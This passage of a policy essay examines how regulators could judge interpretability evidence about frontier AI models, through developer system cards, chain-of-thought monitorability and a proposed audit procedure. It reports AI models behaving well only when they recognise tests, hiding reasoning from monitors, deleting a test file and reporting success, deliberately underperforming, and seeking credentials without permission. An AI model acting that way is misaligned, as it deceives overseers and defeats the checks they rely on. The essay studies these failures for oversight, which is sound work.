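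The argument from need is a good reason to fund research, but it is not evidence that the research will succeed. Its supporters can reasonably add that the methods are young. Smith and colleagues admit that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in autoencoders from one that somebody will fix. Orgad and colleagues partly blame slow progress on weak incentives, because researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful. Barez and colleagues, who survey work on both complete understanding and the more modest goal of useful tools, say it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient to address the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

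### What each view implies for a mandate

If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, a legal duty to run sparse autoencoders or trace circuits would waste a nontrivial amount of money and might displace better tests. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a powerful processor to train one autoencoder for a single layer of a model with two billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. Hendrycks and Hiscott's view is compatible with a duty to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, provided that the law lets developers use whichever method works best. Either a probe or a language model that reads transcripts could qualify under such a rule.

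Under Nanda's view, a law could require white-box tests alongside others, but could not accept a clean result from them as sufficient. A developer with a deception probe would still have to run behavioural tests, control what the model can do and monitor it after release. The most useful number to report would be how many known faults only the probe caught. The EU's Code of Practice could already accommodate this, since it calls for evidence that an evaluation is accurate without prescribing the method.

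The optimists' case depends on better methods arriving, so it supports measures to speed up their development. Access for outside researchers would help, because most published tests use small or open models. A duty to disclose failed experiments would also help, since the 2025 results saved other teams from repeating the same mistakes. A legislature that shared this optimism could also pass a testing requirement in advance that would take effect only after independent teams had shown that a method caught faults simpler tests missed. No method has yet met that standard for deception in a frontier model.

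## What developers publish about their models' internals and reasoning

Anthropic publishes interpretability results when it releases a frontier model, although no law requires it to. The first results appeared in September 2025, before any of the American reporting laws took effect, and fill about 26 pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's reports since then, and OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra a year later, suggest what developers would disclose under a law that let them choose their own methods.

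### Finding "this is a test" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers often test a model's conduct by inventing a situation in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own wrongdoing. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises the situation as a test, may behave better than it would in real use. As training went on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more often that it suspected a test, and it rarely did anything harmful in those responses. Anthropic could have excluded those responses from scoring, but this would work only if the model mentioned it whenever it recognised a test.

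The researchers therefore looked at what training had changed inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, several of the ten features whose activation had risen most were for fake or fictional material. One, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", responds to false statements and made-up terms. On ordinary documents, the activation of these features hardly changed. For one set of tests, the researchers measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have activated them.

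A second method exaggerated the differences between two models. The researchers replaced the new model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, with

amplified score = new + α × (new − old)

With α = 1, a token that scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets 3. When the researchers amplified the differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way, the model more often described the scenarios as tests. In one example, it did so where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned a test.

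To find out whether these suspicions affected the model's behaviour, the researchers used steering. They chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the activations away from these directions at every token and repeated the tests.

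| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaves normally | Misbehaves with awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in the invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, but only some of these suppressions made it misbehave. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones, and the model never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour did not come from disturbing the model in general. The control is less convincing for the four directions from paired prompts, because the researchers did not adjust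 those to a common strength.

### What this says about the good scores

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much better than Claude Sonnet 4 on these tests, and the experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. On the invented temptations, misbehaviour had fallen by about 11 percentage points, and suppressing the most effective direction raised it again by 8 or 9 points. Recognising the test could therefore explain at most about three quarters of the improvement, or slightly more. On research sabotage, it could explain only a small part of a fall of more than 40 points.

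These shares may be too high. The researchers picked directions and steering strengths that had visible effects, and 8–9% is the highest result among 14 attempts. They also compared a steered Sonnet 4.5 with an unsteered Sonnet 4. Anthropic suspects that its other models are sensitive to tests too, so Sonnet 4 might also have misbehaved more if the researchers had suppressed its awareness of being tested.

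The directions may also have represented more than the model's suspicion that it was being tested. If one of them combined "this is fiction" with something like caution, suppressing it would have made the model less careful as well as less suspicious. Anthropic considers this unlikely but cannot rule it out. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and the researchers thought the steering might just have damaged its reasoning.

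They therefore also checked whether the features mattered when nobody was steering the model. They collected ten responses to each of 100 prompts, using an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned tests too often to provide enough responses that didn't. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. The features seem to explain very little of why the model behaved well on one occasion and badly on another.

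In longer simulated conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own. In one scenario, it managed a mine and prioritised production even after learning that runoff was poisoning people in nearby villages. Without steering, it recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may just remind the model of its ethical principles. If so, tests would still underestimate the harm the model might do without that reminder.

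Anthropic also reported finding no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, and said that no features for deception or secrecy had appeared in its comparison of versions. It called these experiments "far from airtight". The comparison looked mainly for features that had changed between an early version and the final one, so it could have missed a feature that was equally active in both. The comparison also covered only one layer, and an autoencoder may have no feature for deception even if the model represents deception.

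None of this appears to have decided whether Anthropic released the model. Its account of the decision concerns tests of dangerous capabilities, which determined the safeguards for the release. Anthropic did recommend that such audits become a standard part of pre-release testing. It also acknowledged that even perfectly understanding how the model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough to predict how it behaves in real use.

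### Suspicions that later models did not write down

Evaluation awareness soon affected what Anthropic published. The Claude Haiku 4.5 system card omits the full results of one group of tests because the model had often recognised them as tests, according to a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic expected the model to be suspicious even when it didn't mention being tested, and no longer trusted the results to represent real behaviour. Withholding them was probably the honest choice, but it left readers knowing less about how the model behaved under extreme pressure.

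Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than the model before it, but Anthropic warned that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. A developer that only counts written remarks could therefore report an improvement when its model still recognises tests but has stopped mentioning them. The result can also depend on how mentions are counted. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz notes that the model mentioned tests more than recent models did on one measure and less on another.

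Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes an attempt to measure directly whether the model suspected a test without writing so. Researchers trained an earlier version of the model to describe activations briefly in ordinary language, much like the activation oracles in the auditing games. They used it to describe Mythos Preview's activations just before each reply in simulated audits, excluding conversations that openly mentioned testing. Another AI model then judged whether the descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview suspected a test.

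The model showed no sign of suspicion in 83.0% of replies, was ambiguous in 9.4% and showed suspicion in 7.6%, usually without putting it into words. But 28.7% of conversations contained some unwritten suspicion. A developer could truthfully publish either 7.6% or 28.7%, and a reader who saw only one would not know how much the figure depended on whether replies or conversations were counted.

Anthropic compared these results with 465 real internal coding sessions. Only seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3%) showed unwritten suspicion, so the method doesn't find it everywhere. But most of those sessions were presumably routine, while the audits involved dramatic situations such as a threatened shutdown. Anthropic accepts that the rate might be higher when more is at stake in real use. A fairer control would use real conversations as dramatic as the tests, though a developer might have few of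 these.

The descriptions may also be inaccurate. Anthropic warns that the method can invent details, and trusts it mainly when the same concept keeps recurring. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed with the descriptions only weakly. Both methods had flagged all four of the system card's detailed examples of unwritten suspicion, but these are probably among the clearest cases, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the 7.6% figure is.

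When the researchers suppressed directions linked to testing and monitoring in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The control directions came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Even with the testing and monitoring directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

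In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic said this had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Features as alarms during training

Anthropic also used interpretability to monitor Mythos Preview during training. Researchers selected autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, cheating and unsafe behaviour. They regularly sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. A Claude model then grouped these transcripts and discarded those with a harmless explanation, such as the model writing fiction about the subject. People read the most worrying transcripts.

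One alarm came from an exercise in which a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active while it planned this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. The company sometimes fixed training problems that the alarms revealed, so interpretability influenced the model's development even if it did not decide the release. Anthropic describes several problems that the alarms caught but does not say how many similar ones they missed.

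A steering experiment in the same system card shows why an active feature is hard to interpret. An earlier version of the model had searched for login credentials it did not have permission to use, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening the feature reduced the searching, but so did strengthening it, which the label would suggest should have the opposite effect. The model did the task by ordinary means when researchers weakened the feature, and more often declared the task unsafe and refused when they moderately strengthened it.

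In some other cases, a moderate increase in such a feature made misbehaviour more likely and a larger one made it less likely. The researchers think these features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is forbidden. If so, a regulator could not tell from a report that "features for unsafe actions were active" whether those features made the action more or less likely.

### What written reasoning records

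Developers also cite a model's chain of thought as evidence of how it reached an answer. Each new token can draw on everything the model has already written, so a model solving a long problem can use the text as working memory. When it does, readers can follow the intermediate steps.

A model does a lot of computation between one token and the next that doesn't appear in the text. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" partly by representing "Texas" internally, without writing it. An inference as short as "this is probably a test" can likewise affect a reply without appearing in the written reasoning.

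In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models questions that contained a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, it had evidently used the hint, but its written reasoning often did not mention it.

A similar omission occurred during Mythos Preview's training. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, on the grounds that deleting a file is not modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader at roughly a tenth of the tokens. The autoencoder found no feature for a grader, which Anthropic attributes to gaps in the autoencoder. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent thoughts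 about grading influenced the deletion.

Reasoning text could also contain information in a form that readers would not notice. For instance, a model could use a numbered list to encode one thing and a bulleted list to encode another. Anthropic tested for this by training two copies of Mythos Preview's base model on 9,000 maths transcripts, one with the original reasoning and the other with a paraphrase. Paraphrasing would have removed most codes of this kind. The two copies did about equally well on a maths benchmark, so the original wording probably contained little useful hidden information.

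This is a well-designed test of a narrow claim. It covered only maths and used reasoning from a version of Mythos Preview that had not finished training. As Anthropic itself states, the test also could not show whether the model had left anything out, because a thought the model never wrote down would be missing from both the original and the paraphrase.

Written reasoning can still reveal what the final answer hides. Anthropic had another Claude model screen 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs that Mythos Preview was deliberately underperforming. A researcher read the 20 flagged transcripts and found one real case. Mythos Preview had gained access to the correct answers but submitted a less accurate solution because a perfect one might look suspicious. Someone who saw only the solution could have taken it for honest work.

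An incriminating passage like this is useful evidence even if the rest of the reasoning is incomplete. Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence, because it may omit the incriminating part. Its strength depends on how often a misbehaving model's written reasoning reveals the misbehaviour.

Interpretability might eventually help show what a model's text leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues studied the internal content that a model can put into words in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describe the finding as a reportable part of the activations in a band of middle layers. When Gurnee's team prevented Claude from using this part, it could still converse normally but lost its more complex abilities, according to Anthropic's *A global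 workspace in language models* (2026). The work came too late for the Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview system cards. If the finding holds up, it could help auditors look for thoughts that a model could have reported but did not, though they would still need other methods for the rest of its computation.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and warned that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. Sol could control its reasoning text in 16.1% of cases and Astra in 60.9%, according to the trade publication Forkast.

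OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how much a model's chain of thought reveals about its misbehaviour. According to extracts from Astra's system card in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company measured this in ordinary conditions and in tests that encouraged the model to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease", with lower scores at most output lengths. In the tests that encouraged evasion, Astra could sometimes misbehave without the monitors detecting it.

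OpenAI gives several reasons not to overstate the danger. The evidence that Astra could avoid detection comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try to do so. OpenAI has found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text, so misbehaviour that requires a lot of reasoning should still leave readable traces. Astra also seems to misbehave less than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

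But better behaviour may not fully make up for worse monitoring. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and its reasoning reveals 80 of those cases, so monitors miss 20. If a newer model misbehaves only 50 times but its reasoning reveals half the cases, monitors miss 25. To show whether undetected misbehaviour has risen or fallen, OpenAI would need to publish how often each model misbehaves and how often its reasoning reveals it, measured on the same tasks.

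The number of flags may depend on monitorability. If the monitor in the simulation relied partly on the chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer flags because it wrote less about what it was doing. This would not affect flags for actions that were visibly harmful on their own, such as deleting files without permission. The overview doesn't give enough detail to tell which kind of flag was more common.

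It also doesn't explain why monitorability fell. Much of the press coverage focused on Astra's architecture, a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more computation without writing out the steps. Forkast says the design made Astra's internal traces less legible. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) is more careful, and reports that the experts it cites mainly feared that other companies might take the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

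OpenAI's researchers already knew that this kind of evidence might not last. Several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI still relies on it, and has added monitoring for misbehaviour wherever Astra uses tools outside the company, but it now also emphasises the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Anthropic's descriptions of activations are one candidate. They seemed to reveal suspicions that Mythos Preview had not written down, but nobody has measured how many they miss.

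### How the reports compare

| Model and method | Main claim | Compared with | Stated limit | Link to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: suppressing evaluation awareness | Good behaviour partly depends on recognising tests | Random features and older models | Mechanism unknown | None in Anthropic's account of the decision |
| Claude Mythos Preview: describing activations | The model often suspects a test without writing so | Real coding sessions | Descriptions may be invented | Access restricted, but over cyber capabilities |
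| Claude Mythos Preview: paraphrasing its reasoning | The reasoning on maths hides little information | The original reasoning | The model may leave relevant thoughts out | As above |
| GPT-6 Astra: monitoring its chain of thought | The reasoning is harder to monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol | Evidence of evasion is largely from adversarial tests | Released with wider monitoring |

No finding in the table is known to have stopped a release. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of the system card. Interpretability may have had more influence earlier. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki, reports that Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team that included interpretability researchers checked it. The check could in principle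 have delayed internal use of the model.

Anthropic reports experiments on activations in detail, including results that cast doubt on its own tests, while OpenAI's overview describes no such experiments. But OpenAI's finding about Astra may be more useful to a regulator than some of Anthropic's, because it compares two models on a defined measure and reports that the newer one did worse. The EU's Code of Practice would probably have required OpenAI to report this finding to the AI Office anyway, but not to the public.

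Outside readers have criticised even the detailed reports. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that some conclusions are more confident than the methods justify. It raises the concern that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models as Opus 4.8, so they may agree because they share the same assumptions. The Mythos Preview results have a similar weakness, because an earlier version of the model described the activations and another Claude model paraphrased the reasoning. If all these models tended to overlook the same things, the checks would be less independent than they look.

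Readers who read only the summaries learn much less. Anthropic concludes in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". A sentence like this might well satisfy SB 53, even if the developer published nothing like the 26 pages on Sonnet 4.5.

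## How a regulator could test an interpretability report

Anthropic's one-line conclusion about Claude Opus 5 may summarise extensive work, but a developer that had done almost none could publish the same line. To tell the two apart, a regulator has to restate the line as a claim an experiment could contradict, then find out how good the experiment was.

No official procedure exists for testing an interpretability report. Lan and colleagues call on researchers to develop shared auditing guidelines, and warn against trusting any such system before people have tested it in practice. Their suggestions and the evaluation protocol of Barez and colleagues support a seven-step procedure. In an invented example, a developer is about to release a model that reviews software for security flaws. The developer's report includes the sentence "An analysis of the model's internals found no evidence of deception."

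### 1. State the claim and what would refute it

As it stands, the sentence is almost impossible to refute. It describes only what the developer found, so it would remain true even if the model later deceived thousands of users.

The developer should first define deception. For a model that reviews code, the most worrying kind is concealment, in which the model recognises a security flaw but tells the user that the program is safe. A model that overlooks the flaw would write the same review, so internal evidence could help to tell the two apart.

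The claim also needs to include a number, for example that the model conceals flaws in fewer than 1 in 200 reviews. If the developer tests the model on 5,000 programs with known flaws, more than 25 confirmed cases of concealment would count against that claim.

### 2. Fix the method before looking

The developer trains a probe to detect when the model recognises a flaw. The developer treats a review as suspicious if the probe's score is high but the review reports no flaw, and flags the model if more than 2% of reviews are suspicious.

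A different layer or threshold could change the result. Suppose a probe at any one layer flags a concealing model 80% of the time, and the developer tries ten layers. If the probes' errors were independent, at least one probe would fail to flag the model 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), and the developer could report only that one. Errors at neighbouring layers probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but the developer could still choose which result to report.

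The measure of success can also mislead. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a study on a medical model that reads short patient descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. The researchers copy activations from a run on the original description into a run on an altered one. Some components raise the probability of "urgent" again, so the researchers conclude that these components do the medical reasoning. The auditors check the data and reproduce the main results. They then compare "urgent" with "non urgent" directly and find that several of the components have little effect or the opposite effect.

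For example, suppose the copied activations raise the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20% and that of "non urgent" from 20% to 40%, while other words become less likely. The first measure has doubled, but "non urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent".

A developer can rule out such choices by sending the regulator its layer, threshold, prompts and measure before it runs the test. It can still explore the model afterwards if it labels those results as exploratory.

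### 3. Compare with a black-box baseline

The probe is worth using only if it reveals something that a simpler test would miss. In this case, an examiner without access to the model's internals could give the model the same program in a new conversation and ask it to repair any flaws. If the model repairs a flaw it had failed to report, it may have recognised the flaw all along. The developer should put as much effort into this test as into the probe, because sparse autoencoders often lost their apparent advantage once researchers worked harder on the alternative.

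*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and works with any design. But black-box results may not show how a model behaves in practice if it can recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did, so the paper goes too far in describing them as guaranteed to be faithful to that behaviour.

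The probe also needs its own control. Lan and colleagues suggest testing it on models with random weights or scrambled labels, where its performance should drop sharply.

### 4. Intervene to test causation

The probe may respond to something that often accompanies flaws, such as unusual function names. To check this, the developer can take the part of the activations that the probe reads, copy it from a run on a flawed program into a run on a corrected version, and see whether the model now reports a flaw. Barez and colleagues give a measure for such tests, which in simplified form is

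recovery = (after copying − corrected program) / (flawed program − corrected program)

Suppose the model reports a flaw in 80% of flawed programs and 10% of corrected ones, and copying raises the rate for corrected programs to 66%. The recovery is (66 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.8, so the probe reads much of what the model uses to decide. The measure is unreliable when the two original rates are close.

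Interpretability results are rarely complete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and concealment could depend on the unexplained part. Low recovery may mean that a component does not matter or that backup routes are masking its effect, so examiners should intervene in several places before they rule the component out.

A developer that uses the probe only as an alarm could skip this step, but it would then have no basis for telling the regulator how the model decides what to report.

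### 5. Run the method blind on models with planted faults

An outside team makes 80 copies of the model. It trains 40 of them to conceal flaws, using several training methods and different rates of concealment, and gives the other 40 harmless odd habits. The developer runs its fixed method without knowing which copies conceal flaws or how many do. All the copies must come from the same model because a probe relies on directions that are specific to one network. The harmless copies are used to measure the method's false alarm rate, which was not possible in several of the auditing games.

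Lan and colleagues also suggest testing interpretability tools on networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. Their examples are InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly artificial networks with known circuits, and small networks compiled from written programs. A tool that fails to find the right mechanism in these networks is unlikely to find the right one in a frontier model. But success on these networks would not show how often the tool detects concealment, so the blind trial is still necessary.

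### 6. Publish misses and failed searches

Suppose the method catches 24 of the 40 concealing copies and flags 2 of the 40 harmless ones. The developer should publish both figures and describe the 16 copies the method missed. If most of those 16 concealed flaws only rarely, the regulator learns that the method is weak at detecting rare concealment.

The developer should also report methods that found nothing usable. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different random seeds and paraphrased prompts, and reporting which findings still hold. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can produce different features, so a feature found in one of five runs is weaker evidence than one found in all five.

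A regulator with few specialists could start with the warning signs that Lan and colleagues list. These include relying on attractive diagrams or hand-picked cases without trying to refute the explanation, and using human ratings as the main evidence. Another is that edits outside the supposed mechanism change the model's behaviour about as much as edits inside it.

### 7. Let an outsider repeat it

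An outsider needs the exact model version, code, prompts, random seeds and hardware details to repeat a developer's analysis. Lan and colleagues recommend that auditors reproduce the main results on a small scale with new seeds and equivalent prompts. This can show that a result held only for the developer's own examples.

The report should also state what access the outside auditor had and what methods they used. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing both. Otherwise, "independently verified" could mean that an auditor reran the whole trial or only read the developer's summary.

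### The improved sentence

After these steps, the developer could replace its original sentence with this:

> Our method looks for cases in which the model recognises a security flaw but does not report it. We finalised the method before testing and did not use it in training. It marked 45 of 5,000 reviews (0.9%) as suspicious, below the 2% at which it flags a model. When we asked the model to repair those 45 programs, it fixed the flaw in 6, and we cannot explain these cases. In a blind trial, the method caught 24 of 40 copies of the model trained to conceal flaws, including 8 that repair requests had missed. Of the 16 it missed, 11 concealed flaws in fewer than 1 in 50 reviews. It also flagged 2 of 40 harmless copies. An outside team repeated the trial with new copies and caught 22 of 40.

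This is much less reassuring than "no evidence of deception". The result does not support the developer's claim that concealment occurs in fewer than 1 in 200 reviews, because the method often misses models that conceal flaws in fewer than 1 in 50. A regulator should therefore accept the result only as evidence against frequent concealment.

### What a clean finding is worth

With the results of the blind trial, a regulator can work out how much a clean finding should change its opinion. Let p be the probability of a fault before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The probability of a fault after a clean finding is

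p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

For example, if 100 of 1,000 models have the fault (p = 10%), a method with d = 60% catches 60 of them and misses 40. If f = 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 sound models and passes 855. In total, 895 models pass, and 40 of them (about 4.5%) are faulty.

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean finding | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
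| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

The table assumes p = 10% and f = 5%. With a detection rate of 20%, a clean finding barely changes the original 10%, yet the developer could truthfully write that it found no evidence of deception.

Nobody knows the right value of p for a new model, and the chance of a fault after a clean finding depends heavily on it. With d = 60%, that chance is 0.4% if p was 1%, and 30% if p was 50%. A developer and a regulator who disagree about p can still agree on how strong the evidence is, because a clean finding multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − d)/(1 − f) whatever p is. This factor is 0.84 for the weakest method in the table, 0.42 for the middle one and 0.05 for the strongest.

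### How many planted faults are enough

The detection rate is an estimate. A method that catches 24 of 40 faulty copies could have a true rate from about 45% to 75%. With p = 10%, the chance of a fault after a clean finding would then be between about 3% and 6%.

A method that catches every planted fault in a test may still miss others. If its true miss rate is m, it catches n independent faults in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives m ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer whose method caught all of 10 planted faults can therefore say with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than about 30%. The method would have to catch 60 out of 60 to support a detection rate of at least 95%, and 300 out of 300 to support at least 99%.

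The trials also have to be independent. AuditBench has 56 faulty models but only 14 hidden behaviours. If a method caught all 56, the rule would put the upper limit on its miss rate at about 5%. But models with the same behaviour may be easy or hard to catch for the same reason. If each behaviour counted as only one trial, the limit would be about 20%.

Testing a method on more planted faults cannot correct for differences between planted faults and real ones. The intensive training used to plant faults can leave traces that real faults lack. People can also plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, whereas a real fault may take a form that nobody expected. If a method caught 95% of planted faults but only 20% of real ones, the developer would calculate a remaining risk of 0.6% based on the planted faults, when the true figure was 8.6%.

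As a precaution, regulators could report the detection rate separately for each way of planting a fault and base safety decisions on the lowest rate. They could also learn from released models that turn out to have real faults, by having the developer rerun its old tests on the model and report which ones missed the fault. Such cases would be few and would come too late for the model concerned, but they would provide evidence about real faults.

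### Detectors that developers train against

A detection rate can also become out of date if the developer uses the probe in training, for example by adding its score to the quantity that training minimizes. Training might then lower the score and stop the alarms either by making the model stop concealing flaws or by making it represent flaws in a direction that the probe does not read.

The same problem can arise when a developer retrains flagged models until they pass. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a fault, and a detector catches 9 of them without raising false alarms. If the developer discards those 9, only 1 of the remaining 91 is faulty, or about 1%. Suppose the developer instead retrains the 9 until the detector stops flagging them, which removes the fault from 6 but only hides it in 3. All 100 models now pass, but 4 are faulty.

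The retraining was still worthwhile, because it reduced the number of faulty models from 10 to 4, but it would be a mistake to quote the detector's original detection rate afterwards. Anthropic was sensible to fix the training problems that its feature alarms revealed in Claude Mythos Preview, but a later absence of alarms from the same features is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Amodei's plan to scan a model, retrain it and scan it again would weaken the second scan's evidence in the same way.

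Developers could keep a second detector out of training and use it only for the final test. This helps less if both detectors read similar directions, because a change that hides a fault from one may hide it from the other. A better check is to retrain the copies with planted faults in the same way and then repeat the blind trial. At a minimum, a report should state whether the developer used the detector to train the model, filter its data or choose between versions.

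Behavioural tests have this weakness too. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

### Proofs in place of samples

Every test so far relies on a sample of prompts or models. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They hope a thorough understanding of a model's computations could support stronger assurances.

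In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) show how an explanation of how a model works can be used to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could prove each model's accuracy by running it on every one. They also found that the models solve the task by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most attention. A proof that uses this explanation can cover many inputs at once.

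| Type of proof | Computing operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is incomplete. Wherever it leaves something out, the proof has to assume the largest possible error from the unexplained part. Small errors may cancel out in the real model, but the proof cannot rely on that. The assumed error also grows as it passes from one component to the next, which Gross and colleagues consider a key obstacle.

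*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance. The researchers prove separately that the limit holds for any weights, so a poor explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. A regulator could therefore run the program without trusting the developer's account of the model.

The method is far from ready for frontier models. The transformers in the main experiment had about 8,300 weights each. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a finding about one input also holds for nearby inputs. It reached four layers on an artificial transformer and tested a practical use of the results on a model with 1,218 parameters. Its analysis leaves out discrete tokens, so it does not cover replacing one word with another. *AlgZoo*, a collection of test models from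 the Alignment Research Center, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that are still hard to understand fully. The center's researchers think that models with a few hundred parameters probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

A larger proof would also need an exact definition of success. Finding the largest of four numbers has an exact definition, but nobody has written a formal definition of deception that covers everything a language model might say. Proofs may become useful first for narrow components whose correct behaviour engineers can specify.

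### Access without giving up the weights

Developers have good reasons to protect their models, since stolen weights could help a competitor or a criminal and a detailed report might reveal trade secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can still have nearly full white-box access while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Auditors could run experiments remotely through an interface that lets them record activations, steer the model or train it further, but not copy it. Alternatively, they could develop tests on a mock model and submit them for the developer to run on the real one. Neither option is perfectly secure. Sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but some combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the remaining weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for deciding disputes when a developer objects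 to an auditor's request. They also acknowledge that designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface is still an open problem.

The other option is a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and professional rules could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival developers regularly try to recruit them. For the most capable models, the secure room seems safer despite its inconvenience, because a theft could be irreversible.

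Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the results of a blind trial, because withholding the miss rate protects a developer's reputation more than its technology. The improved report above omits the layer and direction that the probe reads, and a competitor could not work out either from the detection rate. The developer could give those details to the regulator alone.

Casper and colleagues expect developers to restrict auditors' access to their models unless the law requires them to grant it, because an audit may expose weaknesses and create legal liability. In 2024 they found that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had relied on black-box access. Unlike most regulators, the European Commission can now demand much more access.

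### Who would do the checking

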